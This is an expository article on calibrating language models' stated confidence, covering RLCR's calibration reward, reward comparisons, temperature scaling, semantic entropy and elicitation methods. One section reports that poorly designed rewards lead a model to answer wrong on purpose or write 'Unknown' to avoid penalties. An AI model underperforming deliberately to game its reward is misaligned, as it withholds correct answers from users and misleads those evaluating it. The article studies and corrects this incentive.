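In 2022, Lin and colleagues published what they believed was the first demonstration that a language model can learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of three-digit subtractions right, they labeled all its answers to those problems 30%, whether right or wrong.

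They then tested GPT-3 on problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and on multiplication and division. The gap in the table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, computed like ECE but with groups of equal size.

| Source of the confidence | Several answers, Brier score | Several answers, gap | Multiplication and division, Brier score | Multiplication and division, gap |
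|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

What GPT-3 learned carried over to only one of the two new kinds of problem. On the problems with several answers, stated confidence was clearly the best of the four, though it was still too low. GPT-3 found these problems much easier than the ones it had trained on. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had about the same Brier score as a constant probability and more than twice the gap. Showing GPT-3 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training it on 10,000, which suggests that it already had much of the information it needed.

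### A reward for calibrated confidence

Training on examples requires someone to work out the right confidence for each one. Reinforcement learning needs only to know whether the answer was right. The usual reward ignores confidence and so encourages guessing, but Damani and colleagues added a penalty for miscalibration. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

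reward = o − (q − o)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q²
= p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²
= p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by outputting the true chance that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model outputs 70%, and 0.40 if it outputs 100%. An answer with a 40% chance would earn at most 0.16 on average.

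Without the reward for being right, a model could score higher by answering wrong on purpose. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, reported as 70%, would lose 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after training with each of five rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

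| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Right or wrong plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the penalty changes the best expected reward from p² to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. On those questions the model gains by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which earns zero. With the logarithmic score, the model gains by giving up whenever p is below about 0.65. As expected, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions. The doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

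RLCR's reward is a weighted average of scores under the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer at threshold t. Suppose a model with confidence q takes the exam at every threshold and answers only when t is below q. With weights 2(1 − t), its average score is 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, as in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging with any other nonnegative weights also gives a reward that never favors deliberate mistakes.

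The next table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward in Damani and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Right or wrong | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
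| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math | Math | Right or wrong | 72.9 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Math | Math | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Math | Five other sets | Right or wrong | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Math | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration in every comparison and changed accuracy little. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the model no longer reporting near-certain confidence. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

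A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, and equally well on math, but RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions. Part of RLCR's advantage came from having the model write about its uncertainty before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip this step, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies became less than half as long.

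The researchers also sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other questions. A model trained with RLCR may therefore still give too much total probability to rival answers.

### Later methods

Researchers disagree about whether such rewards reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that on five math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was 4.3% less accurate when trained with RLCR than with their own method, DCPO. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the training step that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. This is compatible with the derivation above, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it.

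DCPO avoids the conflict by rewarding the reasoning and the confidence separately, so that each reward affects only its own part of the reply. The confidence reward depends partly on the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier target than a single success or failure. The method lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reward training. Tan and colleagues object that the confidence reward uses absolute distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. Absolute distance from a single outcome would encourage extreme numbers, but averaging over many attempts reduces the problem because the target is then close to the true probability.

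Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, further separate answering from estimating confidence by fixing the answer before the model estimates its confidence. They estimate each answer's chance of being right from several completions, then reward the model for giving higher confidence to answers with a better chance. They report better calibration and error detection with little loss of accuracy. However, rewarding the model for ranking answers correctly cannot by itself make its stated confidence match their chance of being right.

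Supervised training may still be useful as a first stage. *LoVeC*, a 2025 study of confidence in long texts, found that after supervised training alone, a model might favor a score of 10 but also give a high probability to 0, as if the numbers were unrelated words. In the same study, reinforcement learning led models to treat nearby scores as similar. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a supervised stage before reinforcement learning improved the average Brier score, ECE and AUROC of all five methods tested. Without the second stage, AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

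### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that matched how often it was right across ten samples. The plan and its stopping rule were preregistered. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training Gemma on false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right.

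The training lowered Gemma's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6% and the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the plan, this meant the experiment had failed and should stop. The stated confidence was poor because the filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so Gemma could do well in training by always giving 95% as its confidence.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. AUROC stayed at chance in a control with the confidence labels shuffled among the questions, so Gemma had learned more than the format of the reply. But Gemma now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Of the answers it gave 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those it gave 5%, 22.3% were right. Accuracy was about 7.5 points lower than before training, as it had been with the filter, so training on false answers probably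 wasn't the cause.

The rescued model also scored 77.4% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, up from 54.2%, although it had not trained on that exam. Better confidence estimates would not obviously cause such a large gain. Cacioli treats all the results from the second attempt as exploratory until someone replicates them.

### Temperature scaling

A user who knew Gemma's record could simply read its 95% as 77% and its 5% as 22%. Temperature scaling makes this kind of correction with a single number, the temperature T:

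new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Temperature scaling divides a probability's log-odds by a number T, the temperature. Researchers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on answers whose correctness is known, then apply it to new answers. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, and one below 1 moves them away. At T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. For a choice among several options, researchers divide the model's raw score for each option by T before converting the scores to probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues made the same correction by dividing Gemma 3 12B's log-odds by 3.3.

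For the rescued Gemma, a temperature of 2.4 changes 95% to 77% and 5% to 23%, which almost exactly match the observed shares. The temperature was fitted to the same results it is meant to correct, so a fair test would need new questions.

The method takes almost no computing and leaves the model's answers unchanged. The main cost is checking enough answers by hand. It also has clear limits:

- It keeps confidence scores in the same order, so it cannot improve AUROC. A confident mistake still ranks above a hesitant right answer.
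- It never moves a probability across 50%, so it cannot repair a model that says 60% when it is right 40% of the time.
- When nearly all scores are the same, as with Gemma before training, it can bring them closer to the model's overall accuracy, but they still won't show which answers are right.
- A temperature fitted to trivia may be wrong for drug doses.

Someone who only needs to decide which answers to accept doesn't have to convert the scores. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sorting past answers from most to least confident and finding the largest group at the top whose error rate is below a chosen limit. The lowest confidence in that group becomes the cutoff. The scores must rank answers well but don't need to be well calibrated. This method also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones.

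### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) divides the calculation into three steps. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. The simplest version, given in *HalluScan* (2026), uses each group's share of the answers:

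semantic entropy = −Σ (share of group) × ln(share of group)

Suppose a model names the longest river in France ten times, with six answers for the Loire, three for the Rhône and one for the Seine. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. To form the groups, a second language model checks whether two answers imply each other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group and starting a new group if none matches. A strict check can separate answers that a reader would count as the same, such as "the Loire" and "the Loire, which flows into the Atlantic", because the second implies the first but the first doesn't imply the second.

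Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the compute needed with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead fits a probe that predicts the entropy from the model's activations.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution of answers. Like any measure of agreement, semantic entropy therefore misses misconceptions that the model repeats, and a probe trained to predict it will miss them too. HalluScan goes too far in treating low entropy as a sign that an answer has a basis in fact.

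Converting entropy into a probability that an answer is right requires some answers already known to be right or wrong, though sometimes only a few. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) studies activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words. The oracles had to recover a secret word that the other model had learned. When they answered in free text, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence after adjustment on just five known words. The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote down gave no useful signal. The task was narrow, so five examples may not be enough for other tasks.

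### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a similar idea on five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model gave either one estimate or five estimates with weights, which a program averaged. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and estimated the probability that he was a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%, and the weighted average of its five estimates was 1.925%.

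The problems covered five known sources of error: irrelevant numbers, knowledge of the outcome, base rates, conjunctions, and default options. Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance. Some measured the errors themselves, and others measured the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven confirmed an effect in one direction or the other. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. When GPT-OSS-120B was told that an event had happened, it should have given that event a probability of 100%. Asking for five estimates increased its shortfall by 10.7 percentage points. For Sonnet, the same request reduced the shortfall by 4.2 points.

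A follow-up experiment found that the problem came from asking for weights, not from averaging the estimates. Asking for weights raised the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 points, while applying the weights to estimates the model had already written changed it by only 0.05 points.

Breaking the problem into steps looks more promising. In a pilot with GPT-4o mini, the average error was 10.9 points for one estimate, 19.3 for five, and 6.4 when the prompt had the model explicitly update a starting probability. Each figure comes from only four problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

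### Other ways of asking

Good evidence supports asking a model for its probability in a fresh conversation. When Kumaran and colleagues hid a model's first answer, the extra confidence it had gained from seeing that answer disappeared. Tran's results show that a fresh conversation doesn't remove mistakes the model would make anyway. A fresh conversation should also help when a model estimates whether its explanations are correct, but the experiments used factual answers.

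Describing rival explanations at equal length is a reasonable precaution. People judge an event more probable when its description lists more of the ways it could happen, and models might do the same. Cho and Koshiyama found that adding a sentence changed models' estimates, but the added sentences also contained evidence, so the result doesn't show that length alone has an effect.

Adding a "something else" option has had mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues found that "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration on exam questions, while Kapikiran and colleagues found that the probability models assigned to it helped to identify wrong answers. The option is still sensible to include when the choices are explanations, since the listed causes may all be wrong, but the model may assign it too little probability.

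Researchers have also tested asking models about all the options together. In four of the six setups Jhang tested, the probability models gave a combined statement, relative to one of its parts, was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when they judged the statements separately than together. For three options that covered every possibility, asking about them together and scaling the probabilities to total 100% improved one measure of error but did not produce a confirmed gain in accuracy.

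*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary questions. The model writes rival answers to its own and states its confidence in each. If the total is too high, the method scales down the model's confidence in the original answer. For example, if a model separately gives three rival answers 90%, 60% and 30%, scaling them to total 100% reduces the first to 50%. The correction depends on the rivals being incompatible, which the method can encourage but not guarantee.

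### Scoring three rival explanations

Suppose an online shop received 400 orders on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, and the owner asks a model why orders fell. The following procedure combines the methods above and uses invented figures.

1. The owner writes three explanations of similar length: the order counter failed, the checkout page failed, or a rival held a sale. She adds "something else" and decides that the cause of the most missing orders will count as the right one.
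2. In a new conversation, she gives the model the facts and the four options, without any earlier guess. She asks for probabilities that add up to 100%.
3. She repeats this in two more new conversations with the options in a different order, and averages the results.
4. In separate conversations, she asks how often each cause occurs on a given day and how likely such a drop would be if it did. She multiplies the two numbers for each cause and scales the products to 100%.

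| Explanation | Three direct answers (%) | Average (%) | Frequency × chance of the drop | Scaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order counter failed | 45, 35, 40 | 40 | 0.010 × 0.50 = 0.005 | 42 |
| The checkout page failed | 30, 35, 25 | 30 | 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004 | 33 |
| A rival held a sale | 15, 20, 25 | 20 | 0.040 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 17 |
| Something else | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.020 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 8 |

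The two methods agree within about three points, so she keeps the averages. If they had disagreed badly, she would have no general rule for choosing between them, since Potash found that which one was more accurate depended on the model. She could still check some of the parts, for instance by looking up how often the counter had failed before.

An engineer then finds that the counter failed. Brier's original score, on its scale from 0 to 2, is

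(0.4 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.50

Giving each option 25% would have scored 0.75. A model that gave the checkout page 90%, the counter 5%, the rival's sale 3% and "something else" 2% would have scored 1.71.

One score is little evidence about the model, so the owner should keep a record of many such cases. With enough cases, she can fit a temperature to the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. She can also test whether the model underrates simple explanations, provided she marks the simplest option in each case before she learns the cause. Suppose that over 100 unrelated cases, the model gives the simplest option an average probability of 30%, but that option is right in 50. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the count would typically differ from 30 by only about five, so a difference of 20 would be strong evidence of a bias.
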